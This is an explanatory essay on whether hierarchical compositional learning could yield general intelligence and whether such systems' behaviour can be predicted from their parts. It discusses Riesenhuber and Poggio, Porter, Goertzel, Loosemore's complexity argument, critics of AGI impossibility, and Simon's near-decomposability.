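# Hierarchical compositional learning as a path to general intelligence

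## The claim and the terms it uses

Hierarchical compositional learning is a way for a brain or a machine to acquire knowledge in levels. Units at the lowest level respond to simple patterns in the input, units at the next level respond to arrangements of those patterns, and units above them respond to arrangements of arrangements. At every level, units respond the same way to small variations of a pattern. Vision scientists have described perception in roughly these terms since the 1960s. Some artificial intelligence researchers go further and hold that general intelligence can arise from a stack of such learned levels. They also hold that the orderly arrangement lets someone who knows the parts and how they fit together predict how the whole system will behave.

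### Two words with the same letters

*Are Cortical Models Really Bound by the “Binding Problem”?* (Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio, 1999) gives a small example. If a reading system has one unit per letter, and each unit switches on when its letter occurs anywhere in a word, the system can't distinguish "tomaso" from "somato" because they contain the same letters. Adding units for pairs of adjacent letters lets the system tell them apart. Both strings contain *to*, *om*, *ma* and *so*, but only "tomaso" contains *as* and only "somato" contains *at*.

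Composition means forming a unit at one level from a particular arrangement of units at the level below. The unit for *to* responds when an o comes directly after a t, but not when the order is reversed. Pooling means treating several variants of a pattern as one unit. The *to* unit responds to the pair at both the start of "tomaso" and the end of "somato", so it pools over position. A letter unit that responds to both a printed and a handwritten t pools over shape. Pooling deliberately discards information so that there are fewer cases to process at the level above.

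A third level combines pairs the way the second combined letters. One of its units might stand for *to* overlapping with *om*, which gives *tom*. This level is needed to distinguish some strings. "Anata" and "atana" contain the same four pairs (*an*, *na*, *at*, *ta*), so a system that stops at pairs confuses them just as the letter system confused the first two. Triples separate them, since only "anata" contains *nat* and only "atana" contains *tan*. A fourth level could then combine triples into whole words, and a fifth could combine words into phrases.

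Pooling causes a problem when two words appear at once. The phrases "dart park" and "dark part" contain the same letter pairs within their words and the same triples (*dar*, *art*, *par*, *ark*). If the units record only that a fragment occurred somewhere, the word units for "dart", "park", "dark" and "part" will all respond to either phrase, because the system no longer represents which fragment belongs to which word. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* illustrates it with a T and an L seen together, where something must represent which bars belong to which letter, and calls a solution an important step towards artificial general intelligence.

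Smale, Poggio and colleagues (2007), in *Derived Distance*, put the two operations into mathematics. Take an image patch *f*, a smaller stored pattern *t* (a "template"), and a set *H* of positions at which a small window can sit inside the patch. Their measure of how well the template matches the patch is

N_t(f) = min over h in H of d(f∘h, t)

where f∘h is the part of the patch visible through the window at position *h*, and *d* is a distance between small images. In words: slide the window over the patch, compare what lies under it with the template at each position, and keep only the best match. Taking the minimum is the pooling, since it discards the position at which the match occurred. Doing this for every template turns the patch into a list of numbers, and the distance between two patches becomes the distance between their lists. The next stage uses that new distance in place of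 *d*, with larger windows and larger templates, and this is where composition comes in, because the larger templates now count as similar or different according to the smaller ones they contain. Smale and colleagues note that the same scheme would apply to text, with single letters as the templates at the first level and frequent pairs at the second.

### How a network learns its levels

In the letter example a person chose the units, but a neural network has to find its own. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer below by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a fixed curve, such as one that sets negative totals to zero. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. Training compares each answer with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, the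 loss. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, including those in the lower layers, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training a large network repeats it a great many times. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should represent. If a unit for some useful fragment reduces the error, the repeated small steps may produce one, and the layer above can then use it. But a network can reduce its error without forming a tidy stack of levels, so whether one appears has to be checked in each case. *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support cognitive superposition* reports that layers trained to classify pictures or sounds come to respond somewhat like successive areas of the cortex, but adds that recent results have put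 the analogy in doubt.

In this claim, general intelligence means competence across a wide range of tasks, including the ability to learn new ones. It comes in degrees, since no finite system can do well at every conceivable task. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has designed several systems aimed at general intelligence, proposed a sharper definition in *The Structure of Thought* (1994). He defined intelligence as the ability to optimise complex functions of complex environments, where "complex" means unpredictable in detail but somewhat predictable in structure. This definition already emphasises pattern recognition, since intelligence is of little use in a fully predictable environment and cannot help in one where nothing carries over from the past to the future.

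### Versions of the claim

Yaworsky (2018) gives the plainest version of the claim in *A Model for General Intelligence*, written at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The model has physical signals at the bottom, information in the middle and abstract representations at the top. As signals travel upward, many inputs reduce to fewer outputs and details of time and form drop out, leaving slow-changing knowledge at the top. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and its description of the levels is so general that it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it.

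Ed Porter's version is more elaborate. Porter was a regular contributor to the AGI mailing list, where people trying to build general intelligence argued about designs, and in 2008 he was calling his proposed structures "gen/comp hierarchies", short for generalisation and composition. His earlier message, *Do the inference rules of categorical logic make sense?* (2007), explains how the two relate. Moving up a generalisation hierarchy leads from a species to its genus, and moving down a composition hierarchy leads from a whole to its parts. These can amount to the same move, because every part defines a category of things that contain it. (In the letter example, "strings containing *to*" is a category that includes "tomaso" and "somato".) Porter still preferred to keep the two apart, because parts are worth storing if they help build wholes and categories if they help draw inferences, and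 a good part often makes a poor category. He expected patterns to compete for storage, with only a tiny fraction of the possible ones surviving.

Porter wanted hierarchy to make matching flexible. A program that recognises a situation only when it matches a stored description exactly will fail outside a narrow domain. One that matches at several levels at once can recognise a new situation through its familiar parts or through the broader category it falls under. By July 2008 Porter was arguing that general reasoning and language understanding need such hierarchies. He thought Shruti, a neural model of reasoning, fell short without them, because it used categories only for the fillers of its slots and lacked multi-level composition for many of its patterns. He was less sure that hierarchy is sufficient. He had read Riesenhuber and Poggio on the letter pairs and wondered how far their approach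 would extend to language, where keeping every combination distinct might take more units than a brain could hold. He suspected that a hierarchy would do much of the binding and leave the rest to some other mechanism.

The half of the claim that concerns predictability came up in Porter's disputes with Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist on the same list. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore objected that a system of interacting, adaptive units can show global regularities quite unlike its local mechanisms.

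Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) also uses levels, and distinguishes five: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In the letter example, one operation repeats at every level, whereas Yudkowsky's levels are kinds of organisation, made up of specialised processes that depend on one another the way organs do. Removing the heart, he writes, produces a system that stops working rather than a less efficient human. He describes himself as biased against the search for a single essence of intelligence, which he calls "physics envy" and blames for much of the field's failure. Composition and pooling, if offered as a complete explanation of intelligence, look very much like the sort of essence he had in mind. He grants that neural networks are generic, in that they can be trained on any problem where small improvements lead towards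 a solution, but says that this is not the same as generality.

Goertzel's position lies between Porter's and Yudkowsky's. In *The Structure of Thought* he proposes that every mind superposes two structures. One is a hierarchy for perception and movement, in which processes at each level recognise patterns in the output of the level below. Roughly, lines make up simple shapes, which make up complicated shapes, then objects, then scenes. Instructions also travel down, so a process that expects a certain object directs lower processes to look for its parts. Goertzel distinguishes this chain of command from the chain of patterns. A corporation has only the chain of command, and control by levels "in itself, has nothing to do with patterns". The other structure is an associative memory, which links things that share patterns regardless of their place in the chain of command. He holds that neither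 structure can lead to intelligence alone, and that the same connections have to serve both.

In his example, each process in a group recognises a different shape. The memory stores the circle process close to the ellipse process and far from the square process. If the circle fits an image fairly well and the square does not fit at all, the supervising process should next try the circle's neighbours. The hierarchy supplies the supervisor, but the supervisor can choose what to try next only if something records which shapes resemble each other. This is reasoning by analogy, and Goertzel thinks every level of the hierarchy needs it to carry out its instructions. A defender of the simpler claim could reply that a well-learned hierarchy already contains the resemblances, since circles and ellipses share most of their lower-level parts. That may be true of shapes, but it is less obvious for resemblances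 that cut across the hierarchy, such as the one between a heart and a pump, which share few visible parts. Goertzel offered the scheme as a hypothesis about all minds and did not report a test of it.

### Three things called a hierarchy

People arguing about the claim often don't distinguish between hierarchy in the data, in the network's layers and in what the network has learned. We can infer little about one from evidence about another until someone has shown a connection between them.

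Data have a hierarchy when the process that generates them works in levels. The standard example is written English, in which letters form words and words form phrases, whether or not anything reads them. A program that stores whole sentences in a table and looks them up can handle hierarchical data without having a hierarchy of its own.

Layers are part of a network's wiring and do not guarantee anything about what the network represents. In an untrained network with fifty layers, all fifty have random weights. Training does not always help either. If the units only add up weighted inputs, without applying the fixed curve, a stack of layers can compute nothing that a single layer could not. Multiplying an input by one table of weights and then by another gives the same result as multiplying it once by the product of the two tables: W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x.

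The learned representation is hierarchical when some of its units stand for arrangements of other units. Such a hierarchy is usually found in networks with multiple layers, but each level does not need its own layer. For example, a network with a single layer that feeds its output back into itself can combine letters into pairs on one pass and pairs into triples on the next.

A representation might be hierarchical even when the world is not. A reader commenting on Goertzel's blog post *mind world correspondence principle* (2011), which took up the idea that minds mirror the structure of their surroundings, asked "Could it not be the reverse?" Perhaps the cortex is built in levels for other reasons, and so people see levels everywhere. The same reader vaguely recalled the neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins arguing that hierarchy serves efficiency and reuse but isn't essential to function. The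 comment doesn't settle the matter, but it exposes a weak step in the common argument that any intelligent system must represent the world hierarchically because the world looks hierarchical to us. Experiments on artificial data avoid this problem because the experimenter builds the hierarchy into the data and knows exactly what it is.

### Three questions

The claim also combines three questions that have separate answers: whether hierarchy makes learning more efficient, whether it makes behaviour predictable, and whether it suffices for generality. For example, a table that lists every six-letter string with the right response to each is perfectly predictable, but it is hopelessly inefficient to learn and useless for anything except six-letter strings.

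The resources needed for learning are the easiest of these to measure. One can count the training examples, units or computing steps that a layered learner needs and compare them with what a shallow learner needs on the same task. The letter example suggests why a layered learner might need less. There are 308,915,776 possible strings of six letters, but they all draw on the same 676 possible pairs. However, this argument is about storage, and gradient descent may never find a compact description even if one exists. The claim would be supported by a proof that shallow learners need vastly more examples on some realistic class of problems, or by experiments in which the number of examples needed grows slowly as levels are added to the data. If shallow learners learned just as efficiently on data known to be hierarchical, that would count against the claim.

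Smale and colleagues ran a very small comparison of this sort. Their program classified handwritten threes and eights by finding the most similar labelled image, with either one or ten labelled images of each digit, and they shifted the images by up to six pixels. Two stages of matching generally beat one, and both handled the shifts better on the whole than a plain pixel-by-pixel comparison. The test used 100 images and two digits, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. Their more useful observation is that it is unclear whether the hierarchy would offer any advantage over a single stage without shifts and changes of scale. The benefit they had in mind depends on pooling over such variations.

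Predictability can mean several things. Anyone can work out by hand which units "tomaso" will switch on, because signals there travel only upward and the units stay fixed. Goertzel's design also sends instructions downward and has a memory that keeps rearranging itself, so its behaviour depends on how those loops unfold. Predicting the details also differs from predicting the outline. Goertzel, writing in 1992, used the weather as an example. Nobody could then compute the temperature in Las Vegas on July 4, 1999, but a forecast of 95 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit was safe. For a system meant to be generally intelligent, an outline may be all that anyone can predict, and it may be enough if it covers the behaviour people care about. The claim would gain support if someone could inspect the units and their connections, state in advance what the system will do in situations nobody has tried, and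 be right more often than a person who has only watched its past behaviour. Explanations produced afterwards are much weaker evidence. Repeated surprises from a system whose parts its builders understood well would be evidence against the claim.

Sufficiency is the most ambitious part of the claim and the hardest to test. The best evidence for it would be a system that had no machinery beyond learned composition and pooling, did well on many unrelated tasks, and learned new ones. Evidence against it would be a kind of task on which such systems keep failing until their designers add a different sort of mechanism, such as Goertzel's associative memory or a mechanism for binding. Working systems nearly always contain other machinery, so finding a hierarchy inside a capable system shows that the two can occur together, but not that the hierarchy explains the capability. Testing that requires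 removing the other parts and seeing what the hierarchy can still do.

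## The argument that local rules do not predict global behaviour, and the replies

Richard Loosemore argued that someone could know every unit in a hierarchy and every rule the units follow, and still be unable to work out what the whole system will do. He objected more broadly to the habit of designing a mind on paper and expecting the finished machine to behave as planned.

### The argument in steps

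Loosemore set the argument out in August 2006 on SL4, a mailing list where he had been disputing with Yudkowsky about how to build an intelligent machine. Part of the text had been on the list since September 2005, under the title *The Relevance of Complex Systems*. In outline:

1. Systems made of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt can show regular overall behaviour that nobody can derive from the rules the units follow.
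2. A machine that acquires its own knowledge of the world needs units of this kind.
3. Nobody, therefore, will probably be able to derive its overall behaviour from its rules.
4. So a designer who starts from the desired behaviour and reasons down to rules for the units will probably end up with a machine that does something else.

Loosemore later called the gap between rules and behaviour the global-local disconnect. His standard example is Conway's Life, a game on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules contain nothing about movement, yet a group of five live cells called a glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, and larger patterns called glider guns produce gliders indefinitely.

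Loosemore holds that no equation could take in the rules of the Game of Life and give back all the regular forms that appear in it. That seems right, but the behaviour of some individual forms can still be predicted. Once someone has noticed the glider, anyone can predict that a lone one will have moved 100 cells along its diagonal after 400 steps, without working through the steps in between. The rules allow that prediction, but they don't specify which patterns are worth looking for.

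Loosemore's case that intelligent machines need such units rests on experience, though he offered no survey or count of cases. Yudkowsky favoured designs based on Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Loosemore allowed that the inference rule itself might be as predictable as any ordinary program, but argued that a working mind also has to form new concepts and connect them to things in the world. He wrote that whenever people add such adaptive machinery, the system becomes chaotic, dead or complex.

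The step from there to failed designs depends on a difference between how a system's parts behave and how the whole behaves. Yudkowsky's side wanted a machine that reasons well about probabilities, and proposed to build it out of parts that calculate probabilities. Loosemore thought a complex system whose parts and whole behave alike would be a rare exception. He compared the plan to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit well in any small area but not over a larger one. Yudkowsky had offered to show how Bayesian methods, with infinite computing power, would handle any subtlety of intelligence Loosemore could name. Loosemore replied that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same offer about the planets, since enough epicycles (circles moving on circles) will fit any orbit, and they would still have been wrong about what moves the planets.

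The same suspicion applies to anyone who builds a machine from units that compose and pool because human thought seems to work that way, but it isn't decisive. A calculator made of one-digit adders adds long numbers, so parts and whole can do the same kind of thing when an engineer picks the parts for that purpose. Loosemore would answer that a calculator does not adapt.

Loosemore also concluded that if working general intelligences are complex in his sense, nobody can absolutely guarantee that one will be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for a machine that is reliably good for humanity. Some other properties can be guaranteed. An engineer can cap a program's replies at a hundred characters and guarantee the cap, however complicated the program is. But whether a machine is good for humanity depends on everything it does and on how the world responds, so his conclusion about Friendliness is hard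 to reject if the earlier steps of his argument hold. Loosemore allowed for weaker indications of Friendliness, and added in a postscript that the whole worry might turn out to be mistaken.

### The untidy one per cent

Loosemore said that readers kept misunderstanding the argument, so he invented an example for the AGI list. He imagined that evolution, while improving simple nervous systems, produced "concept-builder" units that are in constant conflict with one another. At any moment most of the units are inactive. Some create new units, and some fix on a small cluster of their neighbours and persistently track what it is doing.

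Someone using introspection would see little of this. One unit would seem to stand for *chair* and another for *upside-down*, and when units spawned a new one, two concepts would seem to combine into a third. The observer would call this composition. They might well decide to build a cleaner version in which every unit has a precise meaning and new concepts form by a precise rule, and might regard everything left out as noise.

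In Loosemore's story the cleaned-up copy fails because the original depended on the fighting, much as an ecology depends on competition among its species. Even if 99 per cent of the system were understandable, it could lose most of its intelligence without the one per cent that serves no visible purpose. The builder could not simply add the missing piece afterwards. Loosemore wrote that there would be "no relationship at all" between what the missing mechanisms do for the system and what they look like, so the builder would have to search through every possible mechanism. He guessed that this might take a computer the size of a planet and as long as evolution took, and even a billionth of that effort would be far too much.

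This is his most direct challenge to orderly hierarchies, because it explains how one could describe a mind well and still be a bad design for building one. The argument is weak evidence, since he simply stipulated that the one per cent was essential and named no real system in which anyone had found such an ingredient. He presented it as an argument about risk, saying that nobody knows how likely it is that intelligence is like this, that nobody will be able to find out before committing to a design, and that being wrong would be so damaging that builders should assume it is. He also thought that fifty years of disappointing AI research were just what one would expect if he were right.

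He instead wanted systematic experiment, which he called "theoretical psychology". Researchers would build many systems with different local mechanisms, measure how each performs as a whole, and learn by observation how the two are connected. By 2013 he was proposing software that would generate families of models from adjustable settings. He also wanted researchers to stay close to the human design, since evolution had already done most of the search for a workable design.

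The proposal is hard to reconcile with the concept-builder story. Experiments are useful only if similar mechanisms tend to give similar results. If there were no relationship between a mechanism and its effect, earlier trials would be no help in predicting the next one. Staying close to the brain's mechanisms reduces the number of trials needed but doesn't remove this difficulty.

### Four warning features and a search engine

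In an April 2008 post on his blog, Loosemore listed four features that ought to make a designer worry about a mechanism. A mechanism has memory if what it did earlier affects what it does now, and development if its character changes over time. It has identity if the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part as well as on their types. It has nonlinearity if the functions describing its behaviour are deeply nonlinear, so that doubling a cause need not double the effect. Loosemore wrote that these four were enough. He claimed that nobody would find a natural or engineered system that had all four and was understood, and that no engineer had ever tried to make such a system conform to a behaviour chosen in advance.

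Porter strongly suspected that this was false. He admitted that he couldn't think of a counterexample he was sure of, and asked the list for help. He later reported that several members had described systems with all four features that worked roughly as their designers intended. His own guesses included Soar and LIDA, two research programs that model human thinking. He came to rely on the example of Google's network of computers, which stores vast records, keeps revising its indexes, tailors advertisements to individual users, and makes many decisions by nonlinear rules. It had run for about a decade and stayed remarkably stable.

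Loosemore replied that he had meant only to rule out extending narrow systems into general ones, not the narrow systems themselves. He said builders had been "mollycoddling" their programs by running them for short periods, keeping them in restricted environments and supplying the meanings of their symbols. Without that protection, he argued, complexity would dominate over a lifetime of independent learning. Porter pointed out that the blog post had contained no such limit. He also asked how large a system has to be, or how much of each feature it needs, before design fails, and Loosemore could not give a figure.

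Porter was right about the claim as Loosemore first worded it, and a warning about scale is difficult to use if it doesn't specify the scale. But his examples establish less than he thought. They show that people can build such systems and get roughly what they wanted, but not that anyone derived the behaviour from the parts, because engineers can reach the same result by testing a service, watching it run and correcting it. That is close to what Loosemore was recommending. Porter agreed that getting all the components of a large intelligent system to work together automatically was the one really big problem left, apart from the hardware and the tools to program it.

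### Unprovable facts and irreducible computation

A blogger who read Loosemore's paper on the subject in March 2008 accepted that intelligence involves a global-local disconnect but denied that this counts against designing it by logic. The post distinguishes two ways rules can fail to yield answers.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that some mathematical facts are true but cannot be proved from the accepted axioms. An example is the exact probability that a randomly generated program will ever produce any output. Stephen Wolfram describes another limit, which he calls computational irreducibility, where the outcome of a process can be found only by running it step by step. A planet's orbit is reducible, because an equation gives the planet's position a century ahead without calculating the days between. Irreducibility is a much milder limit than Chaitin's, because anyone willing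 to run the whole process can still find the answer.

The blogger considered irreducibility the more relevant of the two to AI. A planning program has to search through many possibilities, and nobody would need it if its author could predict the result from the rules. So the disconnect appears in systems that people have designed by logic, and it doesn't mean the logic has failed. The author of a chess program can't predict its twentieth move, but knows the move will be legal and has good reason to expect a strong one.

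The post then concedes that on hard problems a program cannot search everything and has to approximate, and that good approximations seldom follow from the statement of the problem. General intelligence would need approximation at every step, so work on it might have to rely mainly on the experimental method. A commenter considered the issue less important, arguing that programmers have known since Turing that no general method predicts what programs will do. They occasionally prove a subroutine correct, but never a whole system, and still write software that works.

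Loosemore replied in the comments that the blogger had attacked a position he did not hold. He based his case for complexity on low-level mechanisms, not on difficult behaviour such as planning. The systems that scientists call complex share a common pattern, he argued, in which units depend on one another in "tangled and nonlinear" ways. He wrote that every proposal for an intelligent machine tends towards such mechanisms, especially once its designer explains how the machine will develop. He feared that early design choices could trap researchers in a set of designs that contains no solution. The only workable designs, he suggested, might need a few parameters that have no meaning at the higher level but act as a kind of glue.

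This deals with the planning example but makes the argument harder to test. Loosemore conceded that the common pattern is very hard to define and that no fixed set of features always produces complexity, so there is no way to tell in advance whether a particular design has the problem. He added that if he were right, researchers would never find clear evidence of it and would always blame their failures on not having done enough work yet. A critic could fairly reply that, in that case, the history of AI can't be evidence of the problem either.

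### Could levels keep disorder contained?

None of these replies uses hierarchy. The closest Porter came to arguing that levels keep disorder in check was in December 2007, when he argued that experience would do so. He and Loosemore had been discussing Copycat, a program that solves puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?" by letting many small, partly random processes compete. Copycat uses its randomness successfully, and Porter thought a much larger system could too. It would draw most of its patterns fairly directly from recorded experience, and when it tried something new, memories of what had worked in similar situations would act as millions of "guiding hands". He hoped they would keep it "from suddenly going weird on us".

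Loosemore answered that a system's experience can correct what it learns but not what its designers have fixed. Suppose they decide that every stored fact will carry one number for how true it is and another for how reliable that number is. This may work for simple facts but fail for complicated ones. If so, no adjustment will help, because the decision has already excluded every design that could succeed. Porter expected such mistakes to require some major software revisions, which are common in new kinds of complex system. He thought waiting for neuroscientists to explain the brain would be worse, since less scrupulous groups might build general intelligence first.

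A defender of hierarchy could give a stronger reply, though Porter did not give it in these exchanges. If each level affects the next only through a small number of stable units, the processes inside a level can be disorderly as long as those units come out the same. Conflict among Loosemore's concept-builders would then not prevent prediction of the level above, provided it stayed within one level. Ten on-off units, for example, have only 1,024 possible combinations, and predicting the level above requires knowing only which combination occurred, not how it arose.

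Suppose a small disturbance at one level causes a disturbance *c* times as large at the next. After *n* levels, its size has changed by a factor of *c*ⁿ. If *c* is 0.5, ten levels shrink the disturbance to about a thousandth of its original size. If *c* is 1.5, they make it nearly 58 times larger. The disturbance shrinks only if *c* is below one, and pooling might keep it there. Pooling suppresses variation within a category, so a unit that responds to a smudged t exactly as it does to a clean one removes the smudge completely. But pooling can also magnify variation at the boundary between two categories. If the smudge makes the t look like an l, the levels above receive a clean signal for the wrong letter, and "tame" becomes "lame".

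The reply also assumes that influence between levels runs in only one direction and that the units connecting them keep the same meaning. In a design like Goertzel's, instructions travel down as well as up, so a disturbance can circulate between levels. In a system that goes on learning, the connecting units may themselves change what they represent. Loosemore's own example, the Game of Life, also provides a good answer to the reply. Its cells are perfectly well defined, with no disorder beneath them to affect their behaviour, and the unpredictability comes from how they interact. A hierarchy could likewise pass well-defined concepts to its top level and still have a top level that nobody can predict. A defender needs a way to tell which levels are predictable on their own, and researchers have since stated exact conditions for that.

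Loosemore had no general objection to hierarchy. When Porter asked the list in 2008 how widely Riesenhuber and Poggio's solution to the binding problem applied, Loosemore agreed with their central point that combinations of features at several levels can constrain one another enough to determine which part belongs to which whole. He said he had held that view for a couple of decades and found the letter-pair example trivial, since neural networks commonly used letter triples in the late 1980s. When Porter asked which of the brain's tasks could avoid the binding problem in this way, Loosemore replied that all of them could.

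Loosemore's doubts were about scale. Porter had described a vision system, built by Thomas Serre in Poggio's group, that recognised objects about as well as people do in a quick glance. It needed 23 million stored patterns to handle images of 160 by 160 pixels. Loosemore suspected that if the number of patterns grew with the square of the image's width, the approach would be useless for higher levels of thought, where "completely different" mechanisms were probably at work.

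The number of patterns grows with the square of the image's width, but so does the number of pixels, so this growth isn't alarming in itself. Doubling the width would require 92 million patterns. The growth becomes a problem if meanings vary along more dimensions than pictures do, which was Porter's worry. Serre's system used about 900 patterns for each pixel. At that rate, a four-dimensional space with 160 positions along each dimension would need nearly 600 billion patterns, several times the number of neurons in a human brain. The estimate is crude, since a system that learns may store patterns only for the small part of the space it encounters. Still, it shows why Loosemore could accept that hierarchical constraints solve the binding problem in principle, yet doubt that adding more of the same levels would produce thought.

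### From difficult to impossible

Loosemore believed that people could build a general intelligence if they changed their methods. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that complexity makes this impossible. They claim that a machine as intelligent as a person would have to be a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system, and that engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour to write it. The brain is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They conclude that a machine with the general abilities of a crow is also impossible.

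Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" in a strong sense, claiming mathematical impossibility. This is the kind that applies to the halting problem, since no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They distinguish it from physical impossibility, which comes from the laws of physics, and from technical impossibility, which new technology might remove. Their example of technical impossibility is controlled fusion that yields more energy than it consumes.

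In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) distinguishes the claim that no known method can model complex systems from the claim that no method could. He finds that the book supports the first but only asserts the second. He points out that the unsolvability of the halting problem has been proved, while the book's claim has not. To get from the first claim to the second, the book appeals to the difficulty of inventing new mathematics and to the pessimism of Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that, according to one textbook that the book relies on, complex systems can be understood and are algorithmic.

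Even a proof might not help them, because of the premise about emulation. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour (producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method) from emulating it (going through the same internal steps). Most AI researchers want only the outputs, which needn't be perfect. People drive, talk and plan with incomplete models of the world and make mistakes, so a machine could make mistakes too and still fall within the human range.

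The book describes the models it considers out of reach as "adequate and synoptic". Rapaport reads "adequate" as "perfect", which may be too strict. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, gives a milder reading, on which the predictions need only be accurate enough to be reliable in the context where someone needs them. This makes the standard more reasonable, but it also makes impossibility harder to establish, since people usually find out whether a model is good enough for a given purpose by trying it.

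Networks trained on text now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though language was supposed to be the clearest case for the argument. Rapaport quotes the book's claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport's own view that such models lacked any real ability to reason or make plans is also out of date, because their successors do both during long technical tasks. Developers built these networks without emulating a brain, and nobody had a mathematical model that predicts a brain's behaviour.

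### What later AI has tested

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, partly supports Loosemore's argument. His description of intelligent systems fits these networks well. They have memory, they change during training, every weight has its own value, and without nonlinearity their layers would be equivalent to a single layer. His advice about method has also held up. Nobody derived the behaviour of a large language model from the rules its units follow. Researchers choose an arrangement of layers, train it, measure the results and try another, and they often develop the theory afterwards. Because this method is largely experimental, its success does not refute his warning against reasoning from desired behaviour down to local rules.

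His forecasts were less accurate. He expected anyone who strayed far from the human design to face a hopeless search, but language models borrow little from the brain beyond layers of simple connected units. The search was manageable because gradient descent does not try mechanisms blindly. It uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which is a usable relationship between a local part and a global result. "No relationship at all" is therefore wrong about the weights. It is less wrong about the choice of layers and connections, which still depends heavily on trial and error, but even there a change that helps one network often helps the next.

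Some useful ingredients do look like his senseless one per cent. Training programs often switch off randomly chosen units at each step, which seems harmful but tends to make the finished network better on new inputs. Engineers found this without a planet-sized computer, and they can plausibly explain that it helps by preventing any unit from relying too heavily on another.

A falling loss shows that a network is doing better on its training examples, but it does not reveal what mechanisms the network has formed or let developers predict how those mechanisms will behave in unfamiliar situations. Trained models have surprised the people who built them. No one has produced the absolute guarantee of good behaviour that Loosemore called impossible, and developers rely on tests, which provide the weaker kind of indication he allowed.

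Loosemore's prediction about a lifetime of independent learning is still mostly untested. Most language models' weights stop changing when training ends, and developers train a replacement when they want a better model. By his standards this is mollycoddling, because the system never has to keep developing for years without being reset.

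## When a higher level can be predicted without the one below

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon made an observation much like Loosemore's. He called a system complex when someone who knows its parts and the laws of their interaction still can't easily infer the properties of the whole. But he was more hopeful about prediction. He thought most complex systems in nature are hierarchies, made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, and that their behaviour is often much simpler than the number of parts suggests.

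### Two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for hierarchy is a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on, though each watch takes 111 small assemblies (100, then 10, then 1).

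Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Hora completes a ten-part unit in about nine attempts out of ten. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which happens about 43 times in a million. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. His arithmetic was rough. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, the average number of parts a watchmaker must add before getting *n* in a row is

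((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

This comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and 10.6 for each of Hora's assemblies, or about 1,170 for a whole watch. The true ratio is therefore nearly 2,000. Simon's figure is about twice as high because he counted roughly five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when most attempts reach all ten. The advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone interrupts the work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a thousand for each part added, Tempus needs only about 1.5 times as long as Hora.

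The story explains why hierarchies might be common, since complicated things form much faster when their intermediate stages are stable. It also has some bearing on whether hierarchy makes learning require less trial and error. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it blindly takes about 50 billion billion tries on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. A learner that can recognise a correct part and keep it has a similar advantage.

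But the watchmakers' story is about assembly, and it doesn't help explain when a higher level can be predicted without the one below. The wheels of a running watch all depend on one another, so jamming one stops the rest, whether the maker assembled them in groups of ten or one at a time.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's argument about prediction depends on a different property, near-decomposability, which means that a system's parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly between them. He imagines a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, the temperature will even out within each room in a few hours and across the building in several days. Once each room has an even temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to track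 the changes that follow.

In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) showed mathematically that a nearly decomposable system behaves like two simpler systems added together. A set of independent subsystems accounts for its short-run behavior, and an aggregate system with one variable per subsystem accounts for its long-run behavior.

Four cubicles are enough to show this. Cubicles 1 and 2 are in one room, and 3 and 4 are in the other. Each hour, every cubicle's temperature moves 0.4 of the way towards that of the other cubicle in its room. Cubicles 2 and 3 share the wall between the rooms, so each also moves 0.01 of the way towards the other's temperature. If the cubicles start at 30, 10, 20 and 0 degrees, their temperatures are as follows.

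| Hour | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 | Gap between room averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 3.8 |

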